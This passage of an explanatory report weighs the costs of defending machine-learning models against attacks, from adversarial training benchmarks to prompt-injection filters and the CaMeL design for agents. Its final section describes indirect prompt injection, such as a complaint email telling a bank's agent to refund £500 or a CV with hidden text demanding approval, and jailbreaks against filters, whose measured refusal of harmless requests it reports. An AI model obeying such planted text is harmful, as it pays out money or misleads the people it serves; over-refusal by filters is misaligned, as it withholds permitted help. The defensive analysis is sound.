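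Natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right until an attacker makes a permitted change. For the last network in the table above, the natural error is 20.4% and the boundary error is 37.7%, which add up to a robust error of 58.1%.

TRADES has a separate term for each part and minimises

(1/n) Σ [L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + β · max D(p(xᵢ), p(xᵢ′))],

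where p(xᵢ) is the list of probabilities the model gives for the original picture, p(xᵢ′) is the list for an altered one, and D measures how far apart they are. The maximum is over all permitted versions of the picture, and in practice a few PGD steps approximate it.

With β at zero, this is ordinary training. Raising β makes the model's answers steadier, whether or not they are right. A model that called every CIFAR-10 picture a cat would have no boundary error, but it would be wrong about nine pictures in ten. Somebody has to choose a value between these extremes, because the formula doesn't determine which is best for a given business.

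Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests every model against the same set of attacks. In its listings from about 2020, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model has 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy. A TRADES model with the same type of network has 84.9% and 53.1%, which is about two points lower on clean accuracy and nine points higher on robust accuracy. Many security teams would consider that a good trade, but a company that is never attacked would notice only the loss in clean accuracy.

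### Is the trade-off inherent?

The invented problem proves that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable in real data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) argues that common picture collections are different. The measured distance between pictures of different classes was typically three to seven times the usual attack limit, so a cat picture altered within that limit is still closer to the original than to any ship in the collection. A rule that is both accurate and robust must therefore exist, because a rule could give every picture the class of the original it came from.

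This argument is a good answer to the claim that no model could ever be both robust and accurate, but it is less useful to someone who has to train one, because it shows that a rule exists without showing how to find it. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that a picture can be far from every other class and even farther from the rest of its own. An unusual cat might look more like some of the dogs than like any other cat in the training data. A model that classified new pictures by the closest known example would get this cat wrong, even if the classes never overlapped.

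Other kinds of data may not be separated at all. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that five contained examples with nearly identical features but different labels. In one of them, separating the classes would have meant removing about a third of the examples. Payment records could easily have the same problem, since a thief and a customer can both buy a £40 gift card at noon. Yang and colleagues' reply is therefore weaker for the bank than for a company that sorts photographs.

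Another reply is that robust models lose accuracy because they have too few training examples. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan et al., 2020) studies a remedy called robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data. Researchers train an ordinary model on labelled examples, use it to label many new ones, and then train a robust model on both sets. TRADES suits this method well because its second term compares two of the model's predictions and doesn't use the correct label.

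In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models on a small artificial problem shrank as the training set grew, and robust self-training removed most of it. Tsipras and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on real images, where adversarial training raised clean accuracy with very few training examples and lowered it with the full set. Both results could hold if the gap opens once an ordinary model has enough data to use weak features and narrows again with much more data, but neither paper tested that whole range on one real dataset.

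Later models offer better evidence that data matter. Croce and colleagues list several versions of one type of network, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10. The ordinary version has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A 2019 version that also learned from unlabelled pictures has 89.7% clean and 59.5% robust accuracy. A 2023 version that learned from pictures made by an image generator has 92.4% clean and 67.3% robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy, compared with the ordinary version, therefore fell from 5.1 points to 2.3 while robust accuracy rose. The training methods also differed, so extra data may not explain all of the improvement, but at least part of the 2019 loss was not an unavoidable result of making the network robust.

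### What do the best models lose?

For the best ordinary models, the most convenient source is Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, who compared 186 models on RobustBench with models that had no protection. This table sets his figures beside the most robust models in Croce and colleagues' tables:

| | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
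|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet, changes up to 4 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 91.00% |

The gap in clean accuracy is 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, this means the robust model makes more than 12 times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. The robust models date from 2024 or earlier, and someone may have published a better one without submitting it.

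This comparison overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often have better designs and far more training data. Bunzel's tables give the same best scores for models with and without extra data. That is probably a labelling error, since CoCa, the model with 91% on ImageNet, was trained on billions of images from outside that dataset. When he compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. These averages include many old models that nobody would choose today.

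Which gap matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between two finished models should compare the robust one with the best ordinary model it could use instead, whatever its design. A data science team that wants to know how adversarial training will affect its existing model should compare models of the same design. Bunzel is right that papers should report such a baseline, because a manager cannot tell from a clean accuracy of 84% alone whether the model lost two points or ten.

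Newer papers have not settled whether the loss will disappear. *Robust Alignment* (2026) claims to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy on small networks, but it judges methods by the mean of the two, and few companies would value a point of each equally. The defence in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raised robust accuracy by about five points on one small network but modestly lowered clean accuracy, which the paper describes as a common trade-off.

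The table also leaves out image changes that no attacker made. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. The researchers add that adversarial training helps on average across all the kinds of damage they tested, such as blur and noise. Still, even a data scientist who takes security seriously would have a sound reason to object to adversarial training if their cameras work in a foggy port.

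### How weak tests make models look robust

The robust accuracy in these tables is an upper limit, because a better attack might have fooled the models more often. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A team that ran only the first test would have overstated the network's robustness by more than ten percentage points.

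Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), two are improved versions of PGD that use different measures of loss. A third, FAB, searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs, without gradients. A picture counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so blocking only one kind of attack does little to raise a defence's score.

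The choice of attack can change which model looks more robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested ImageNet models on 1,000 pictures with both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. One model scored higher than another under PGD (48.4% versus 46.0%) but slightly lower under AutoAttack (42.4% versus 43.1%).

Some defences fail much more badly because they hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest ten before it reaches the model. A tiny change to a value of 104 still gives 100 after rounding, so the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and the test misses the weakness, but an attacker can still change 104 to 106, which rounds to 110.

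A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, knowing how it works. Against the rounding defence, the tester could calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then check each altered picture on the real model with rounding. Letting the tester know how the defence works follows the security rule that secrets will get out.

MeanSparse, which appears on the RobustBench leaderboard, adds an extra operation to a model that has already had adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack for the original model and 44.78% for the MeanSparse version. When testers adapted the attack to the extra operation, the MeanSparse figure fell to 42.25%, which erased the apparent gain. The same difference in attacks probably explains why Bunzel reports 75.28% robust accuracy for a MeanSparse model on CIFAR-10, while Croce and colleagues report 73.10%.

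RobustBench's listings from about 2020 include three published defences with 89% to 94% accuracy on unaltered inputs but less than 0.3% under attack. Anyone who deployed them would have had almost no protection. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude defences that make gradients useless, introduce randomness or run an optimisation while making a prediction, unless they come with a mathematical guarantee. They argue that AutoAttack usually measures the robustness of the remaining models accurately, and they accept results from adaptive attacks where it doesn't.

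A test can also be too harsh for its purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without special protection below 10% accuracy, which made it useless for comparing them. The paper also cites criticism that AutoAttack changes pictures so much that the altered ones are easy to detect. If a company checks its inputs for tampering, testing the model alone with AutoAttack may exaggerate the danger. But the check is part of the defence, so an adaptive attacker would try to evade it too.

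### Which costs are likely to remain?

Training a robust model will probably continue to take more computing than ordinary training. A model cannot learn to resist attacks unless training somehow takes them into account, and searching for them takes additional passes. Better methods may reduce eight passes to two or three, but cheaper hardware will make both kinds of training less expensive. Proper testing is also hard to avoid, because each new kind of defence may need an attack designed for it.

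The loss of accuracy on pictures looks more temporary. It has fallen with more data, larger networks and better training, and people can classify the altered pictures without difficulty. However, Tsipras and colleagues note that people score lower than models on some picture tests, possibly because the models use fragile details that people ignore. A robust model would have to ignore those details too, so it might never be as accurate as the best ordinary model.

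A loss of accuracy is harder to avoid when the accuracy depends on something the attacker controls. The bank's proposed field for the age of a buyer's account raised recall by six points, but a criminal shop could enter any age it liked. A detector that has to catch a fraud whatever the field contains cannot use the field to catch it. No amount of data, computing power or training would recover those six points under that threat model. The bank could recover some of them by changing the threat model, for instance by using the field only for shops whose records it has checked. It would then have to pay people to check shops, and measures of accuracy don't include that cost.

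## How often are models attacked, and what is protection worth?

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks on machine-learning models. Few practitioners say they have seen one, but most don't look for them. Even without a count, a company can calculate how common attacks would have to be to justify a defence that reduces accuracy. For some models, that threshold is below one input in a hundred.

### What practitioners have seen

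The first estimate that did not rely on news reports came from *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, for which Kathrin Grosse, Lukas Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. They asked whether people had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said they had. It would be easy to take this as the share who had seen an attack on a model, but most of the 24 described something else or gave no usable description:

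| What they described | People |
|---|---|
| An attack on a model | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| An ordinary attack, such as the theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Five respondents (3.6%) described an attack on a model, and even that may be too many. Two wrote about self-driving cars that misread images and planned dangerous paths, but they doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A third had seen job seekers spam a system to improve their results. The last two reported poisoning. One gave almost no detail, and the other said that employees labeling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

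The survey could have missed attacks. Some of the nine unclear answers may have concerned models, and up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience. One respondent had watched users try different comments to learn what set off a spam filter, and then share the results. That is evasion by trial and error, but the respondent mentioned it only in answer to a later question about membership inference. People with nothing to report were also probably more likely to drop out, which would make attacks look more common than they are. Nine people declined to fill in the questionnaire after looking at it because they knew too little, had not come across such attacks or thought the topic irrelevant to their field.

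Before naming any attack, the researchers asked respondents which security problems worried them most. They sorted the answers by theme, and one answer could count under several. Attacks on models came up 21 times, ordinary security problems 35 times, and general worries about data 52 times. Only 17.2% of respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was likely or very likely, while about half thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

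People who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data, and those who dismissed evasion said much the same about the model's inputs. Others doubted that anyone would bother to attack. These are good reasons when they are true, but the workers who sabotaged the labels already had the data because the company had given it to them to label.

### What outsiders can reach

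Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, followed this up by asking 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to their systems. They then worked out which attacks that access would allow:

| Attack | Share of respondents whose system allows it |
|---|---|
| Evasion, with access to the model itself | 4.1% |
| Evasion, without access to the model itself | 34.6% |
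| Copying the model | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | 37.3% |
| Backdoor, through the training data and a live input | 4.7% |

A quarter of respondents said outsiders could reach nothing. Another quarter left at least one access question unanswered, so the true shares may be higher than those in the table.

An attack's success also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Of 11 published evasion attacks that work without access to the model, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 24% of respondents allowed outsiders more than 1,000 queries, and most of those set no limit. Another 15.5% allowed some queries but fewer than 100, which would stop most of the published attacks. Most companies offer outsiders either almost no queries or as many as they like, so few fall in the middle range that researchers have concentrated on.

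These figures measure opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. They also leave out some of the most likely attackers, because Grosse and colleagues grouped a company's clients with its employees rather than with outsiders. At the invented bank, a dishonest shop that sends payments to the fraud detector is a client. The bank could truthfully answer that outsiders had no access and still be open to the attack its security team fears most.

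Respondents who knew more about security worked on systems that were no less exposed. The researchers suggest that access may depend on things they did not measure, such as the business model. If so, a security team will find it hard to close off a model that customers pay to use.

### Do real attackers use gradients?

Researchers mostly measure robust accuracy with attacks that use a model's gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals seldom use gradients because easier methods work. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by a gradient-based attack.

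They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the model gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, so experts had to check them by hand. Most were simply unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined a small number of the others, they found tricks known for decades.

The study is good evidence that simple tricks cause problems for modern models, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. It sampled only pages that the model was unsure about. If an attacker had made the model confident that a phishing page was genuine, the page would not have gone to an expert and the study would have missed it.

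A 2021 contest also supports the argument. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last. A criminal who wants to save time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, but research papers usually count queries and leave out the hours spent.

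Real systems also have defenses outside the model. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has several layers that mix machine learning with other checks. The first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts. The system delays its response and bases it on several layers, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change helped. An evaluator who tested only the model would learn little about whether the spam gets through.

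Apruzzese and colleagues say plainly that attackers do subvert machine-learning systems with simple tactics. Their claim is about the attackers' method, and data scientists could easily take too much comfort from it. If the claim is right, a defence against tiny gradient-based changes may be a poor purchase even for a company under constant attack, because its attackers are using other methods.

The argument also depends on people noticing attacks and reporting them. None of the data scientists whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, and a company that discovers one has little reason to publish it. A successful evasion also looks like an ordinary mistake in the records. When a fraud detector lets a payment through, the customer complains and the bank counts one more missed fraud, but the count doesn't show whether the thief was lucky or had studied the detector.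 Apruzzese and colleagues accept that the question is open, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

Unreported attacks are a reason to distrust a low estimate of how often models are attacked, but they are not evidence for a high one. A security team that wants money for a defence needs better evidence than the fact that nobody has looked for attacks.

### Three incidents

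The best-known cases involved little or no mathematics. The website VirusTotal runs uploaded files through many companies' antivirus scanners and shares the results, which those companies can use to train their models. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how McAfee's researchers found that a set of ransomware samples on VirusTotal had all been compiled at the same moment. Someone had turned one original into many variants with a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some of the variants did not run, but scanners still classified them as the same ransomware. This shows that a stranger could put misleading examples into data that many companies share, though not how much worse any company's model became as a result.

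In the second case, which the Chinese payments company Ant Group reported, two people in China got past the face recognition protecting a local tax system. They bought photographs of other people's faces, turned them into video, and used modified phones to pass the video off as live camera footage. Adversarial training would probably not have helped, because the video looked like the right person.

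Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users taught it to produce racist posts. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) mention Tay in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* but leave it out of their review of real attacks because people manipulated it by hand. They also exclude cases that lack a second detailed account, which leaves eight, several of them demonstrations by researchers. Excluding manual attacks makes sense in a paper about automated ones, but a company whose chatbot insults its customers will hardly care whether the attackers used an algorithm. Anyone who quotes a count of attacks should say which kinds it includes.

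Recent research has done little to settle how often criminals attack predictive models in real use. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a working malware detector, but the researchers carried out the attacks themselves. They used gradients to find promising changes to a file, then tried many candidates. They note that a real attacker could instead pick candidates at random and keep whichever worked best, without needing access to the model's weights. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on models that detect intruders in network traffic, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of criminals using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than a new search. The last two cases in the 2026 edition of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, concern language-model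 agents, which raise separate problems.

### An experiment with a pedestrian detector

Since the frequency of attacks is so uncertain, it helps to turn the question round and ask how frequent they would have to be. This requires two measurements from the same system: what a defence costs when nobody attacks, and what it saves when somebody does. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, provide both for a model that finds pedestrians in street photographs, as a self-driving car must. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind TRADES.)

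They used 2,975 photographs from German cities for training and 500 for testing. One version of the detector had no defences. The other combined four: adversarial training, mixing patches of different training pictures, stopping the training early, and a final step in which one model learned to imitate another. These are the miss rates for pedestrians who were reasonably large and mostly visible:

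| | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| One-step gradient attack | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that works | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Both attacks together | 61.4% | 22.8% |
| Poisoned training labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |

The defended detector also took 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 11 centimetres in those extra eight milliseconds, which seems tolerable. The extra misses on clean images are harder to accept. If the miss rate were a simple percentage, the defended car would miss 15 more pedestrians in every 1,000 when nobody was attacking it.

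### The break-even share

Let p be the share of inputs that someone attacks, c the extra misses that the defences cause on clean inputs, and g the misses they prevent on attacked ones. Let k be the cost of a miss on an attacked input divided by the cost of a miss on a clean one. Compared with the undefended detector, the defences add (1 − p) · c to the average cost and save p · k · g. They break even when the two are equal:

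(1 − p) · c = p · k · g

Solving for p gives

p = c / (c + kg).

For the one-step attack, c is 11.4 − 9.9 = 1.5 points and g is 35.6 − 14.9 = 20.7 points. If a miss is equally harmful with or without an attack, k is 1 and p is 1.5 / 22.2, or about 6.8%. If a miss under attack is ten times as harmful, k is 10 and p is 1.5 / 208.5, or about 0.7%.

Counting the misses among 10,000 pedestrians shows the same thing. When k is 1 and 5% of the pedestrians are under attack, the undefended detector misses about 1,119 and the defended one about 1,158, so the defences do more harm than good. When 10% are under attack, the undefended detector misses about 1,247 and the defended one about 1,175, so the defences are worth having.

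The choice of k can matter more than anything in the experiment. A collision is just as bad for the pedestrian whether or not someone caused it on purpose, which is an argument for setting k at 1. But someone who discovers how to hide pedestrians from one car could do the same to every car with the same software, at a time they chose. The manufacturer might then have to take all those cars off the road. Setting k requires a judgement about the business and its duties to other people, so neither a data scientist nor a security analyst can get it from a test result.

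The formula leaves out the cost of building and running the defences. If that cost, spread over all inputs, equals that of d extra points of clean misses, the break-even share becomes (c + d) / (c + kg). When d and k are both 1, the share rises from 6.8% to 11.3%.

For poisoning, which affects every input at once, p is the chance that someone has poisoned the training data. The attack in the experiment altered the labels with a probability of 10%, and the defences prevented 8.9 points of misses. With k at 1, the defences would be worth having if the chance of such an attack was above 14%. That seems high for a company that controls its own labels, but not for one whose labellers have a grievance, such as having just been told that they will be replaced.

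Raff and colleagues published a similar calculation. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model makes no more mistakes on attacked inputs than on clean ones. They find that if an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile, ignoring the cost of training. Under their assumptions, g for the pedestrian detector would rise to 88.6 points and the break-even share would fall to 1.7%.

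These assumptions favour robust models, but Raff and colleagues still advise most companies not to build one, because they expect attacks to be rare and training to be expensive. They acknowledge that this expectation is a judgement, and it can't be derived from their formula. They also think other measures are usually cheaper, such as making users register or retraining often enough that an attack soon stops working. They agree that a robust model is one of the few options for an antivirus product that anyone can buy and take apart at home.

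### Why 6.8% is only a rough figure

The share of pedestrians that a detector misses depends on its threshold, just as the fraud detector's recall does. Zhang and colleagues measured this share at nine false-alarm rates, from one per 100 images to one per image, and took the geometric mean. This is lower than the ordinary average when the values differ. For miss rates of 5% and 20%, it is 10% instead of 12.5%. A real car runs at one threshold, so the share it overlooks could differ from this mean, and c and g could both be different too.

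The loss on clean images is also uncertain. In a separate comparison in the same paper, with slightly different training settings, the miss rate on clean images was 11.3% without defences and 16.35% with them, a loss of about five points instead of 1.5. If the gain under attack stayed the same, the break-even share would be about 20% with k at 1 and 2.4% with k at 10. Doubling the strength of the adversarial training raised the clean miss rate to 23.65%.

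One-step attacks are weak and can make a defence look better than it is. A stronger attack could raise or lower the break-even share, depending on which detector's miss rate it increases more. Suppose it made the undefended detector miss 90% of pedestrians and the defended one 40%. The gain would grow to 50 points and the share would fall to 2.9%. If the two figures were 90% and 85%, the gain would shrink to five points and the share would rise to 23%. The company can find out which case applies only by testing with the stronger attack.

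The attacks in the experiment also needed the model's gradients and changed the image data directly. Someone standing by the road can't get the gradients or edit the data. He might instead wear a printed pattern or put a sticker on a sign, and the defences may work better or worse against that. A company needs to know g, the gain, for the attacks its own opponents are likely to use, and nobody has measured that in this case.

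Finally, p can change, because attackers respond to the defences they find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks designed for particular defences that got round seven of the nine it examined. When a defence fails this way, the company loses g but goes on paying c. A good defence can persuade attackers to go elsewhere. The company then benefits more than the formula suggests, because the defence has also lowered p. The defence may later look like a waste because there are so few attacks.

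A company can at least put an upper limit on p, the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues recommend having experts check a random sample of predictions. If they check n inputs and find no attack, the company can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. It takes 43 clean results to rule out a share of 6.8%, and about 415 to rule out 0.7%. Checking costs little compared with adversarial training, but it only works if the experts can recognise an attack. The limit also applies only to the past month, and the share could change in the next.

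### A sales forecast and a fraud detector

Imagine a supermarket chain that predicts how many cartons of milk each shop will sell next week. The model uses the chain's own sales records, and only the chain sees the forecasts. Suppose adversarial training would raise the share of seriously wrong forecasts from 10% to 11% when nobody has tampered with them, and lower it by 20 percentage points when someone has. With k at 1, the break-even share is 1 / 21, or about 4.8%. In a chain with 1,000 shops, someone would have to tamper with about 48 milk forecasts every week for the training to break even.

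An outsider probably wouldn't go to that trouble over milk. A more plausible culprit is a shop manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast, and who records some sales late to keep the forecast low. The chain should deal with this by checking its sales records, which will also improve the forecast. If the security team insisted on a less accurate model, it would be wasting the company's money, and the data scientists would be right to refuse.

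The fraud detector is different because some of its inputs come from criminals. The bank should calculate p, like recall, as a share of frauds only. As a share of all payments, p could not exceed 0.5% in the example, even if every thief had studied the detector.

The disputed field, the age of a buyer's account, raises recall from 80% to 86% when nobody lies. If recall fell to 50% on frauds where a dishonest shop had entered a false age, refusing the field would raise recall on those frauds by 30 points, because the old detector still catches 80% of them. With k at 1, the break-even share is 6 / 36, or one fraud in six, which is about 83 payments out of 100,000 in the example. The data science team is right that the bank catches more fraud with the field if shops lie about fewer frauds than that, and the security team is right to refuse it if they lie about more.

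A higher k may be justified here too, because a shop that has learned which age gets payments through can use that age on many cards, starting with large payments. If such a fraud costs the bank three times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to 6 / 96, or about one in 16.

The bank has an advantage over most companies because customers complain about the frauds it misses. Its investigators could take 100 recent frauds and check the ages of the buyers' accounts against an independent source. This check would prove very little before release, since no shop gains anything by lying about a field the detector doesn't use. The bank would have to switch the field on for a small group of shops, wait for complaints, and repeat the check.

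## How does the dispute change with language models and agents?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can also take actions such as sending an email or making a payment. Most requests to them have no single correct answer, so accuracy is a poor measure of the drawbacks of protecting them. Protection may make a system refuse harmless requests, respond more slowly, cost more to run, or leave tasks unfinished because it has fewer permissions.

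Customers notice these drawbacks more than they would notice a slightly less accurate fraud detector. A customer whose harmless question gets a refusal can complain the same day, while nobody can identify the particular fraud that a better detector would have caught.

Suppose the invented bank builds an agent for its complaints department. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up payments, opens disputes and issues refunds of up to £500. The data science team wants it to settle complaints on its own. The security team objects that anyone with an email address can send text to a program that pays out money.

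### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that a language model reads, so that the model does what the attacker wants. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the user supplies the instructions, from indirect injection, where someone else hides them in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for the user. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. At the bank, a thief could add a line to a complaint telling the agent to refund £500 to his account.

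Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command. A language model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's email together, as one series of tokens, and predicts what comes next. The bank can put markers around the email and tell the model not to obey anything inside them, but the markers and the warning are only more tokens. Training can make the model more likely to heed the warning, but can't guarantee that it will do so for every email.

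The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice to reduce both the risk and the damage, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too great.

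Better separation of instructions from data would not fully solve the problem, because an agent is often useful when it acts on what it reads. If a customer's email says "Please send the refund to my new account," that sentence is both part of the email and a request the bank may want to carry out, but a thief would write the same sentence.

### What filters cost

A filter inspects what goes into or comes out of a language model and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on the drawbacks of its own filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. These filters guard against jailbreaks, in which users word their requests so that a model gives out information it should withhold, such as how to make a chemical weapon. The figures therefore don't measure how well filtering would protect the bank from a thief's email.

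Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two versions of a defense against jailbreaks. People spent thousands of hours trying to find a jailbreak that worked on most forbidden questions, and the prototype withstood them, but it refused too many requests and needed a lot of computing. A second version needed less computing and did about as well on automated tests. The full paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version added 23.7% to the computing needed for answers. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Quoting the thousands of hours alongside the 0.38 points therefore combines the robustness of one version with the refusal rate of the other.

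The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, spends most of its effort on suspicious conversations:

1. While the model writes its reply, a simple formula called a linear probe calculates a harm score from numbers inside the model. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed those numbers.
2. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate, smaller language model examines the reply together with the question.
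3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the smaller model, and refuses if the result is too high.

The researchers compared this system with three others, including a rebuilt version of the earlier design. They recorded a serious weakness when a single attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Added computing, with the earlier design as 100 | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
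|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that sees question and reply together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, better filter if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with the probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The like-for-like comparison in the table shows that refusals fell by about a third. Comparing the 2025 paper with the 2026 one suggests a larger fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The extra computation fell much more than the like-for-like refusal rate. If the earlier design added about 23.7% to the computation needed for an answer, the final system adds less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the rebuilt filters were not identical to the originals.

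The improvement in robustness is less certain. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the earlier design, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the earlier rate, testers would find 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The testers' questions and rewards also changed during the project.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of the refused requests may have been dangerous. This is a minor drawback for a general chat service. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did, so chemists and biologists are probably refused more often than the average suggests. A company that sells an assistant to chemists should measure the refusal rate on chemists' questions.

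Filters against prompt injection can reduce an agent's performance far more. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on agents, using attack cases that its researchers generated. PromptArmor and a filter based on DeBERTa, a small language model, each cut the share of successful attacks from 17.5% to 7.5%, so a security team that compared only these figures would have no reason to prefer either. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with the DeBERTa filter. All the published percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests only about 40 cases, but a gap of 50 points is too large to blame on chance.

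Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences of this kind. This is a good reason to look for a defence that does not have to recognise an attack.

### Limiting what an email can trigger

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, assumes that some malicious text will reach the agent and restricts what it can set off. Suppose an employee asks the bank's agent to open a dispute about the payment in a customer's latest complaint. With CaMeL, it would work like this:

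1. A planning model sees the employee's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the payment reference in it and opens a dispute.
2. A second language model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the reference.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of which values came from the email, and checks them against the bank's rules before each use of a tool.

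If the email also contains a hidden demand for a refund, the demand has no effect, because the program has no refund step. The thief might still trick the second model into returning the wrong reference. Preventing that requires a rule that, for instance, the payment must belong to the customer who sent the email.

The usual test for such defences is *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 629 security tests and 97 realistic tasks that simulate work in an office, a bank, a travel service and a messaging system. Accounts differ on how CaMeL affects task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL keeps performance "comparable", whereas Kolluri and colleagues say that designs of this type reduce completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

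Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents, directed by another agent, and protected each agent with CaMeL. Without CaMeL, this arrangement was about as difficult as the original test. The performance lost by adding CaMeL varied greatly between models, which helps to explain the disagreement.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks successful without CaMeL | Attacks successful with CaMeL |
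|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model is secure. Flash Lite completed so few ordinary tasks that it probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks too.

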